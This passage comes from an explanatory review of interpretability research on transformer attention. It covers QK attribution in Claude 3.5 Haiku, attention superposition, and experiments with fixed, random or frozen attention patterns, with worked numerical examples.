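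In GPT-2 small, the routes for the indirect-object task consisted largely of the heads that earlier patching experiments had found, and some heads that are active on almost any text. Processing 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. In Llama 2 7B, Ferrando and Voita found that heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join the pieces of split words were important across ordinary text. Other components were active mainly on code or on text in several languages.

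They also show how much the results of patching depend on the comparison prompt. In one standard task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier researchers compared this with prompts whose starting year ended in 01. The model still has to avoid 00 with those prompts, and the same heads remained important. The heads mattered less when the starting year ended in 00.

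Chen, van Stein and Plaat make two criticisms of information flow routes in *Every Component is a Lookup* (May 2026). One is that the importance scores have no sign. If the first coordinate in the example above favours the right answer, the second head counts against that answer but still receives 40% of the credit. A route can therefore include components that suppress the prediction without distinguishing them from those that promote it.

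Their other criticism is that the method traces only the values. It takes the attention weights as given and doesn't explain what produced them. In the induction example from the first section, it could trace "Sally" from the earlier position to the second "Aunt", but it could not show that the previous-token head wrote the key that made the induction head read from that earlier position.

Chen and colleagues' alternative method gives signed scores and can trace keys and queries as well as values. On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, it gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of cases, and it recovered three known connections between groups of heads. Their main evaluation uses only this task, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on ordinary text.

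Ranking components with either method is not enough to compare attention and MLP layers fairly. Ferrando and Voita found that MLP layers usually scored higher than heads, but they pointed out that a head is only a small part of an attention layer, while their method treats each MLP layer as a single unit.

### How attention affects what the MLP layers do

In the recall experiments, attention seems to transport information and the MLP layers seem to supply most of the knowledge. These roles are not fully separate, because an MLP layer's output depends on its input, which attention changes.

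Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a score, the dot product of its input weights with the stream, and passes it through a nonlinear function. Suppose the function sets negative scores to zero and a neuron's score is −1, so the neuron adds nothing to the stream. If an attention head adds a vector to the stream that raises the score by 3, the score becomes 2 and the neuron becomes active. The head has changed which neurons contribute to the answer, although the neuron's own weights still determine what it adds.

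In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for this interaction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They selected late-layer neurons whose output raises the probability of one particular token, and collected the prompts that activated each neuron most strongly. Then they calculated how much each earlier attention head contributed to the neuron's activation.

Some heads contributed only in certain contexts. In phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as", one head activated a neuron that promotes "as". A neuron that promotes "number" received input from one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and from another in phrases like "mobile number", so different heads detected different contexts for the same word.

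To check these descriptions, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 explain when each head was active and use the explanation to classify new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5, so clear cases like "as" were not typical. When they removed individual heads, the probability of the predicted token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on other prompts. The difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested.

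The probability fell only slightly, perhaps because backup heads compensated. The test also measured the final probability rather than the neuron's activation, so the head could have affected the answer in some other way. The experiments show that the interaction exists in some cases, but not how much of a model's processing depends on it.

### What determines the order of the steps

In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the last position gets the relation first and the subject only after the MLPs have enriched it. A head in an earlier layer could also read the subject, but it would get less information, as the experiment with early subject vectors showed. The order therefore depends partly on how many layers the enrichment takes, as well as on the fixed sequence of layers, and does not by itself show that attention acts as a scheduler.

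A knockout also can't distinguish moving information between tokens from selecting which tokens it comes from, because blocking attention to the subject would remove its content even from a head that weights all tokens equally. The drop of up to 60% shows that needed information moves directly to the last position in those layers, but not that the heads had to weight the subject more heavily than other tokens. The multipliers for label words are better evidence of selection, because they change how much the model reads from each label without blocking attention to any of them.

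In the GPT-2 comparisons, MLP layers contribute more at the subject, and attention contributes more at the last token. These results don't support the coordination claim that attention organises the whole computation more than other components do.

A narrower claim has better support. The model needs the relation to pick one of the many attributes available at the subject, and attention both delivers the relation to the last position and usually extracts the attribute. Knockouts don't show how the relation affects this choice. It could change where the later heads attend, or what the MLP layers at the last position do with the content those heads bring.

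## Tracing what makes a head attend where it does

Removing heads and blocking attention can show which tokens a model has to read from, but not why a head reads from one token rather than another. To explain that, researchers must find what in the residual streams produced a high attention score and which earlier layers put it there.

### Features and attribution graphs

The streams are hard to interpret directly. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition. To separate the concepts, they train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector x from the model as

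x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b + e

Each f is a feature, and each a is that feature's activation, or how strongly it is present. The vector b is a constant, and e is the remaining error. Training pushes most activations to zero, so only a few features describe any one vector. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

A transcoder applies the same idea to an MLP layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers in a smaller 18-layer model with transcoders, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, they add back the part of each MLP layer's output that the transcoder failed to predict,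 so that the outputs match the original model's exactly.

Ameisen and colleagues then draw an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. These contributions add up properly only if the network between the nodes is linear, so they record the attention patterns on the prompt and hold them fixed.

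A graph built with attention patterns held fixed does not explain those patterns. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph contains an edge from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" as the output. This edge shows that the model repeated "Sally" because a head attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues point out that earlier methods had explained where heads attend in small attention-only models. They found many prompts for which attention did the interesting part of the computation and their graphs were "essentially useless".

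### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues filled this gap with a method they call QK attribution. Before the softmax, a head's score for reading from position k at position q is

s = x_qᵀ W x_k / √d

where x_q and x_k are the two streams and W is the product of the query and key matrices. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either stream while the other stays fixed. We can therefore replace each stream with its sum of features and multiply out the brackets:

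s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) / √d + terms with a constant or an error

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activations and features on the query side, and cⱼ and gⱼ are those on the key side. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms sum to the score. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, the weights alone determine how strongly two features can interact, while the features' activations determine how much the pair contributes on a particular text. A pair contributes nothing if either feature is inactive.

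For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Suppose a head at the second "Mary" reads from "Sue", and each position has two active features. With invented activations and interaction strengths (already divided by √d), the four terms are:

| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature "comes after Mary", activation 3 | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
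|---|---|---|
| "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 3 × 0.50 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

The two matching pairs contribute 4.5 of the total score of 5.0. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in Haiku, where "Mary" interacted with "comes after Mary", the two aunt-or-uncle features interacted with each other, and the cross terms were weak. They also found a term between the constant on the query side and name features on the key side, which makes these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

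Real prompts produce far more terms. If a hundred features are active at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, so researchers sort the terms by size and inspect the largest. Most pairs probably have little effect on the final attention pattern, and *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes an attempt to learn a mask that keeps only the pairs that matter.

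### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's pattern is useful only if that head contributes to the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · attention_h(p_s, p_t)

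The sum runs over the heads h of one layer. The a's are the activations of the two features, the v's are their vectors, and V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. The bracketed term measures how strongly the head converts the source feature into the target feature, and the last factor is the attention weight between the two positions.

Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with a bracket of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A second head has a similar bracket of 0.4 but an attention weight of only 0.1, so its loading is 0.08. The first head accounts for 91% of their combined loading.

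This calculation works only when source and target are one layer apart. If three layers with ten heads each lie between them, the content can go through one of the ten heads or skip past them in each layer, which makes 11³ = 1,331 possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But steps through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the contributions calculated for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts.

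### Four cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to it partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt". They removed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" from what these heads used to compute their attention scores, but left the content available for copying unchanged. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Because the experiment changed only where the heads attended, it is good evidence that the model depends on selection here.

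The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect this is due to self-repair, in which later heads begin to attend to "Sally" when the original ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads.

Kamath and colleagues also examined the first step of induction, in which previous-token heads move information about "Aunt" to "Sally". The attention scores of these heads came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". So on this prompt, the heads seem to respond to the kind of word as well as its position. The researchers left the role of position for later work.

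The second prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, French for 'The opposite of "small" is "', which Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but did not show what caused the reversal. Kamath and colleagues traced those edges to a limited set of heads. When they weakened the "opposite" features in these heads' queries, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

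The third prompt was a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carried "B" to the answer had high scores for positions with "correct answer" features. They tended to read from such positions in any text, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues removed the "correct answer" features from the keys at option B, and in further runs also added them at A or C. The model's answer changed with the features, and the researchers took this as confirmation of the mechanism.

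The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the event named in the question. SAE errors hid how the information from the question arrived, but the model had already marked the right option before these heads read from it.

In a fourth case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour first and then compare, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads, which they called concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and another set, the discordance heads, did so when they clashed. The pair of "banana" and "yellow" features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and "banana" and "red" did the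 reverse.

To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of both sets of heads. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check sums. For "18+5=23?", they responded to whether the 5 fitted a feature for numbers that are five apart.

In this case the heads seem to make the comparison in the attention score itself, so they do more than retrieve an answer that other layers have marked. But earlier layers may have already added the usual colour to the vector at "banana", which would leave the heads with a simpler match to make.

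### A test with many prompts

The researchers picked the prompts for all four cases, and only Anthropic can examine the model this closely. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea without SAEs, on about a thousand prompts at a time in open models.

One study examined heads that, given a mixed list and a category such as fruit, attend to the items in that category. It multiplied each query by the keys of the matching items and averaged the results, then did the same for the other items and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys belong to the category. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of five categories needed only one direction.

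Lee and colleagues then exchanged only these five components between the keys of, say, a fruit and an animal. This moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than exchanging five random directions did. In a second task, the model had to recall which of nine boxes held an object. Some heads used both the object's identity and its place in the list, and exchanging both kinds of information moved most of their attention to the wrong box.

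Neither exchange moved all the attention, so other features must contribute to the scores. The method also finds only features that a researcher has thought to look for. These tests measured where the heads attended, so, unlike the Haiku experiments, they don't show an effect on the model's answer.

### One function, several heads

Self-repair may be only one reason the "Aunt Sally" experiment needed so many heads. A model may also spread one function over several heads, each of which also does other things. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that respond to several concepts.

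Suppose one head splits its weight equally between tokens X and Y, and another between X and Z. If both copy the same kind of content, together they give X a weight of 1 and Y and Z 0.5 each. The pair favours X, although neither head does alone. Someone studying each head separately would see two rather vague patterns.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer language model. Each feature in the replacement had its own weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns. They then trained a second version that tied each feature to a single head. At the same level of error, the second version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of those features linked tokens that seemed unrelated. A more restricted model is bound to fit somewhat worse, but this is a large difference.

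They found signs of the same thing across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. The team called these results preliminary. If they hold up, a single head may often be the wrong unit to explain. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) addresses this by replacing a model's attention layers with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time.

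Another approach is to retrain the model to use fewer attention links between tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave every link an on-off gate. They then continued training GPT-2 to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss almost unchanged (3.50 compared with 3.48). On average, 0.22% of the gates stayed open.

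The new model needed 9 heads to copy a letter from a repeated string, compared with 61 in the original. On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads accounted for 80% of the connection between the "large" features and the output "small". The original model needed more than forty. Draye and colleagues say their result agrees with the antonym case in Haiku, although the "opposite" features in their model acted mainly on the keys, whereas Kamath and colleagues got their strongest effect from the queries.

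The five heads suggest that finding antonyms doesn't require dozens of heads. But retraining may have concentrated a function that ordinary GPT-2 spreads across many heads, so we can't infer from these five how the original model finds antonyms.

### Competition between tokens

QK attribution explains a score, but a head's pattern depends on how that score compares with other tokens' scores. A pair of features can contribute a lot to one score but hardly affect the pattern, because it adds about as much to the competing scores.

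In the "Mary Sue" example, "Sue" scored 5.0. If its only competitor is the first "Mary", the softmax gives "Sue" 96% of the weight. That "Mary" is also an aunt's name but does not come after another "Mary", so it scores 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the query lowers the scores to 3.2 and 0.2, and "Sue" still gets 95%. Removing the "Mary" feature instead lowers them to 1.8 and 1.5, and "Sue" falls to 57%. The aunt-or-uncle pair supplied 30% of the original score for "Sue" but did almost nothing to separate it from "Mary". The pair would matter much more if the competitor were not a name.

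Kamath and colleagues' method gives the terms for every position, including negative terms that keep a head from attending to a token. But they acknowledge that they have no automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter, so a researcher has to look for them by hand.

A group at Boston University starts from the attention weight. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella looked for the smallest set of earlier outputs without which a head would not have attended to a given token. Their first method used a linear approximation to the softmax. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present its successor, ACC++, which uses the softmax itself.

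ACC++ takes its directions from the head's own weights. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the matrix W as a set of paired directions, so that the score before scaling becomes

Σᵣ σᵣ (x_q · uᵣ)(vᵣ · x_k)

Each query direction uᵣ interacts only with its partner vᵣ on the key side, with strength σᵣ. This avoids the thousands of cross terms between SAE features. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs. The method then works as follows:

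1. Choose a head and two tokens between which it attends strongly.
2. Write the streams at those tokens as sums of the outputs of earlier heads, MLP layers and embeddings.
3. Split each output along the head's paired directions. One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight after the softmax, and remove the strongest in turn until the weight falls below a threshold.

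The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating the procedure for each earlier head that sent a signal produces a graph of the whole process from a single run of the model. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 87 nodes and 215 connections, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 connections using the older method.

These paired directions are useful for interpretation only if they correspond to something meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. In a toy model with known features, a few directions were enough to explain the attention only when the relevant features were present. In Pythia, attention generally came to depend on fewer directions during training.

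Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal, and tested whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. It did for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Many of the signals therefore remain unexplained, and the judge, also a language model, can make mistakes.

Their most useful finding concerns a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the answer in the indirect-object task. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four earlier heads wrote a signal at "Kelly" described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head wrote a matching signal at "to". The name-mover head attended to "Kelly" because the two signals matched.

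When the correct name came first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that signal could not identify it, so the same head relied on vaguer signals about repeated and parallel structure. A head can therefore do the same job on two prompts using different signals, and an ablation would not reveal the difference. In Pythia-160M, the graphs varied more with sentence wording than with name order.

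### Control in both directions

These cases support the selection claim, because changing a few features in the attention scores of the right heads can change the answer. They also support the first section's objection to the coordination claim, because earlier layers produced most of the information that led the heads to attend where they did.

Features determine where heads attend, but attention also determines what later layers compute. It moves the content that those layers use to produce new features. The concordance heads, for example, write features that indicate a plausible statement, and later layers use these to produce "Yes". In GPT-2, other heads write the signals that make the name-mover head attend to "Kelly", so attention heads partly control where other heads attend.

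The cases differ in where the decisive step happens. In the multiple-choice question, the model had marked 1945 as correct before the answering heads read from it. In the banana question, the difference between "Yes" and "No" seems to arise in the attention scores. A few selected prompts cannot show how common each kind of case is over a broad range of text, which a claim about the whole model would require.

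The MLP layers' contribution is also hard to measure with these methods. ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused the layer to write that signal. The layer might have depended on input from an earlier attention head, or it might have retrieved a fact stored in its own weights.

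## Models with fixed, random or missing attention patterns

A head with a fixed pattern still carries content between positions, but in the same proportions for every text. Fixing the patterns of many heads at once is the most direct test of the selection claim. If the model then works almost as well as before, it can't have depended much on selecting positions based on the text. This test can cover every head and any text, whereas the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku changed where some heads attended on particular prompts.

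Researchers can fix the attention patterns of a trained model, or train a model with fixed patterns from an early stage. The results can differ because a trained model has adapted to its own patterns.

### Averaged patterns in finished models

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced every attention pattern in BERT and the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa with a constant one. Their method, PAPA, runs the model over a set of unlabelled texts and averages each head's pattern entry by entry. For example, if there are two texts, and a head at position 5 gives position 4 a weight of 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, the head then uses a weight of 0.7 there for any input.

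Hassid and colleagues fixed attention patterns, left the rest of each model unchanged, and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six tasks. Fixing all the patterns lowered the scores by 8% on average, relative to the original models. They concluded that attention is less important in these models than people had thought.

The average hides large differences between tasks, as the scores for the smaller version of RoBERTa show:

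| Task | Original | Averaged patterns | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

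The last column gives the scores with every pattern set to zero, which removes all the attention layers. Many scores stay high, partly because the classifier can combine the vectors of all the words outside the model, which makes attention look less necessary than it is. The paraphrase scores are also less impressive than they look, because some models with averaged patterns did little better than always giving the more common answer.

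Finding names and labelling parts of speech are cleaner tests, because the classifier sees only one token's vectors at a time, so any information about the context must come through the model's attention layers. Removing those layers cut the score for finding names from 0.92 to 0.57, while using averaged attention patterns gave 0.89. Most of attention's contribution to this task therefore comes from moving information between tokens in fixed proportions. About 90% of the averaged patterns concentrate on the token itself and its neighbours, and nearby words often show whether a word belongs to a name.

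Judging whether one sentence follows from another depends much more on selection. Attention adds 0.12 to the score on this task, and averaged patterns recover only about a quarter of that gain, compared with a little over half of attention's gain on the grammar task.

Hassid and colleagues also fixed only some of the heads. They gave each head a trainable number that set the balance between its usual pattern and its averaged one, then fixed the heads that had shifted furthest towards the average. With half the heads fixed, scores fell little or not at all, and in a few cases rose. But when all the patterns were fixed, models with better original scores lost a larger share of their performance. This suggests that findings from 2022 may not carry over to stronger models, although six models are too few to establish a trend.

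A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed the attention patterns of some heads in Qwen3-4B without further training, choosing the heads whose patterns varied least from text to text. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0.4 points with 10% of the heads fixed, 1.8 points with 20% and 4.8 points with 30%. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fixing 30% lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 73.1%. Always giving the more common answer scores about 62%.

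So Qwen3-4B was already losing accuracy well before half of its heads were fixed. The comparison with PAPA isn't exact, though, because Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier after fixing the patterns, and that classifier could make up for some of the damage. Qwen3-4B was tested with its original output layer. The choice of heads also matters. When Li and colleagues ranked the heads by a different measure of variability, fixing 20% of them lowered accuracy by 12.1 points instead of 1.8.

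### Frozen weights that still select

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), Dong, Noci and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from scratch with some of their parts frozen at random starting values. (Dong had also led the 2021 work on rank collapse.) They compared three restricted versions with a standard model:

- **Frozen-QK** never updates its query and key matrices.
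- **Frozen-MLP** never updates its MLP layers.
- **MixiT** gives each head a random pattern that stays the same for every text.

Frozen-QK has random query and key matrices, but its attention patterns are not random. They also depend on the residual streams that those matrices multiply, and training can change the streams.

Suppose a head's frozen matrices compute a score by multiplying the first number in the stream at the reading position by the second number in the stream at the other position. Training can't change this rule, but it can change what the embeddings and earlier layers write to the stream. If they learn to make the first number at position 9 and the second number at position 4 both equal to 3, the score for this pair is 9. The head at position 9 will then read from position 4, as long as the other positions score much lower. Real frozen matrices combine hundreds of numbers,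 but the rest of the model can learn to adapt to them in the same way.

Dong and colleagues tested the models on ordinary text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and on two synthetic tasks. The first is a retrieval task, in which the model sees a list of random key-value pairs and must give the value that goes with one of the keys. The second is the k-hop lookup for which Sanford and colleagues proved their depth results.

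| Model | Log perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | Retrieval | k-hop lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Frozen-QK | 3.16 | 97.01% | 96.73% |
| Frozen-MLP | not reported | 100% | 99.89% |
| MixiT | 4.08 | 11.24% | 48.58% |

In ordinary perplexity, the three language-modelling results are about 21, 24 and 59. Frozen-QK is about 12% worse than the standard model on FineWeb-Edu and about 34% worse on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Dong and colleagues call this surprisingly close, which is fair for a model whose query and key matrices were never trained. Still, the gap is larger than a small technical change to a language model would normally cause.

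A two-layer Frozen-QK model trained on retrieval contained the usual two-step induction mechanism. But the standard model and Frozen-MLP performed better than Frozen-QK as the lists grew longer, so learned query and key matrices help on harder versions of the task.

The paper also proves that one attention layer with frozen random query and key matrices, followed by an MLP layer, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. A function is causal if its output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones. The proof starts from an earlier theorem that standard transformers can approximate such functions. It then treats the frozen heads as random samples from all possible heads, and applies a general result that a suitable combination of enough random components can replace specifically chosen ones.

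This theorem sets no limit on the number of heads, so it doesn't contradict the proof that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to perform induction. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right combination, so the experiments are better evidence that Frozen-QK works in practice.

Frozen-QK supports the selection claim, because it solves retrieval by reading from different places on different inputs. It gives less support to the coordination claim. The query and key matrices were not trained, so everything the model learned about where to read had to be in what its other parts wrote into the streams. Those parts include earlier attention heads, which could still learn what to copy, so the result does not show that the MLP layers determined where the model read.

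### Random patterns that ignore the text

In MixiT, each head keeps the current position's content and adds small random amounts of content from other positions, some with negative weights. This design keeps the vectors at different positions from becoming nearly identical. Training can change the embeddings, the value matrices and the MLP layers, but not the attention patterns.

MixiT scored 11.24% on retrieval, slightly worse than picking one of the listed values at random. Lists had between 1 and 30 pairs, with every length equally likely. A random pick from a list of m pairs is right 1/m of the time, which averages 13.3% over all the lengths. A model that had learned which values were in the list, but not which one belonged to the key, would do about as well as MixiT. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that transports information without selecting it.

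On several other tasks, MixiT's random attention patterns gave slightly higher accuracy than the standard model. MixiT scored 100% on adding ten-digit numbers, compared with 98.6% for the standard model, 96.2% compared with 95.8% on judging whether a string of brackets was balanced, and 92.6% compared with 90.6% on classifying Yelp reviews. In the addition task, the digits to be combined are always in the same places, so adapting attention to each input has no benefit. The sentiment of a review usually depends on its words taken together, and it may not matter much which positions attend to which.

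Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task needs reasoning that adapts to the context. A good score shows that a model can do the task without selection. A poor score is harder to interpret, because MixiT cannot learn even a useful fixed pattern such as "read the previous token". Its high perplexity therefore reflects both the lack of selection and the lack of any learned attention pattern.

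The paper also argues that MixiT cannot approximate functions like induction, because a head with a fixed pattern is linear (doubling all the vectors it reads doubles its output). The head is linear, but the conclusion is too strong for the whole network, which also has nonlinear MLP layers. Heads with fixed patterns can pack a whole text into one vector, and a large enough MLP layer could in principle unpack it and find the answer. Yu and colleagues' estimates, discussed earlier, suggest that this would take an impractical number of parameters for a long text. MixiT therefore probably fails at retrieval because it would need too many parameters, even though the task isn't mathematically impossible for it.

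Memorisation gave nearly the opposite result. The models had to learn 262,144 arbitrary key-value pairs, with nothing useful in the context to look up. The standard model learned all of them. Frozen-QK learned 69%, MixiT 67% and Frozen-MLP only 19%.

Frozen-MLP has about half as many trainable parameters as the standard model, so it is fairer to compare bits stored per trainable parameter. This was 2.98 for the standard model, 2.25 for Frozen-QK, 2.18 for MixiT and 1.13 for Frozen-MLP. (The paper's text gives 1.13 as the figure for Frozen-QK, but only the table's version fits the accuracies and parameter counts.) Learned attention evidently helps with memorisation too, though less than learned MLP layers do. The standard model learned every pair it was given, so it may have been able to store more.

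Freezing the MLP layers hardly affected retrieval but badly damaged memorisation. Using fixed random attention patterns ruined retrieval but left two thirds of the memorisation intact. Anyone who claims that one of these components organises processing in general has to explain why the more important component changes with the task.

### Learned patterns that ignore the text

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) tested fixed attention patterns separately from random ones. They trained language models of about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens, changing the attention mechanism while keeping the number of parameters the same.

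Two of their versions can learn useful attention patterns during training but must use the same patterns for every text. Each layer computes its queries and keys from a stock input, either one passage of 2,048 tokens or a set of random vectors, and its values from the text the model is processing. Training adjusts the weights that turn the stock input into a pattern.

Another version computes queries and keys from the raw embeddings of the current text, so its attention patterns vary between texts but don't depend on the output of earlier layers. A further version uses standard attention but approximates softmax with a simpler formula. The last version replaces each attention layer with an MLP layer, which removes all token mixing.

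| Attention used in every layer | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Approximate softmax | 50.2% | 47.9 | 18.5% |
| Patterns from raw embeddings | 49.4% | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| Fixed, from a stock passage | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Fixed, from random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| None | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0.0% |

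Xue and colleagues report that the versions with fixed patterns keep over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy. This figure overstates the evidence against selection, because guessing scores 39.9% on these benchmarks. The model with no token mixing keeps 77% by the same measure, although it has learned almost nothing that the benchmarks test. If we count only accuracy above chance, the two fixed versions keep about 68% and 84%.

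The loss is much clearer on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 22.9% to just over 1%. In this test the model must predict the last word of a passage, which usually requires information from well before the final sentence. The other benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, which a model can often answer better than chance by recognising which option sounds more likely. A model that has nearly lost the ability to use a specific earlier word can therefore still have a respectable average score.

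The version that uses raw embeddings is also relevant to the coordination claim. Its patterns depend on the text, and it does slightly better on LAMBADA than the model with a fixed pattern from a stock passage, but its WikiText perplexity is no better. One likely reason is that it can't form ordinary induction heads, because a raw embedding contains no information about the preceding token. The version with approximate softmax, whose queries and keys come from the current streams, reached a perplexity of 47.9.

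Xue and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that deriving queries and keys from the current streams is less essential than they had expected, because accuracy without it remained comparable to the standard model's. But their perplexity results suggest that it is essential when every layer is restricted in this way. In these models, most of the benefit of input-dependent patterns seems to come from heads that respond to the output of earlier layers. This fits the cases in GPT-2 and Haiku where one layer's output determines where a later head attends.

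### Mixing restricted and standard layers

The restrictions cost far less when half of the layers kept standard attention. Xue and colleagues alternated the two kinds of layer through a 24-layer model:

| Every second layer | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns from raw embeddings | 51.8% | 38.7 | 23.8% |
| Fixed, from a stock passage | 52.6% | 38.5 | 20.3% |
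| Fixed, from random vectors | 49.8% | 39.3 | 22.0% |
| No attention | 48.7% | 45.8 | 20.8% |

Some of these averages are higher than the standard model's 51.9%, but two of the seven benchmarks have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so a difference of one point means little. Perplexity, which is a more precise measure here, rose by 1% to 3% when half the layers had fixed patterns and by 20% when those layers had no attention. Moving information between tokens in fixed proportions is evidently useful even when other layers select which tokens to draw from.

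Standard attention in every fourth layer also gave competitive results. But models with standard attention in only the last layer, or only the first and last, and fixed patterns from random vectors in the rest, scored zero on LAMBADA. Their other results stayed close to the standard model's, which is another sign that benchmark averages can hide this kind of failure.

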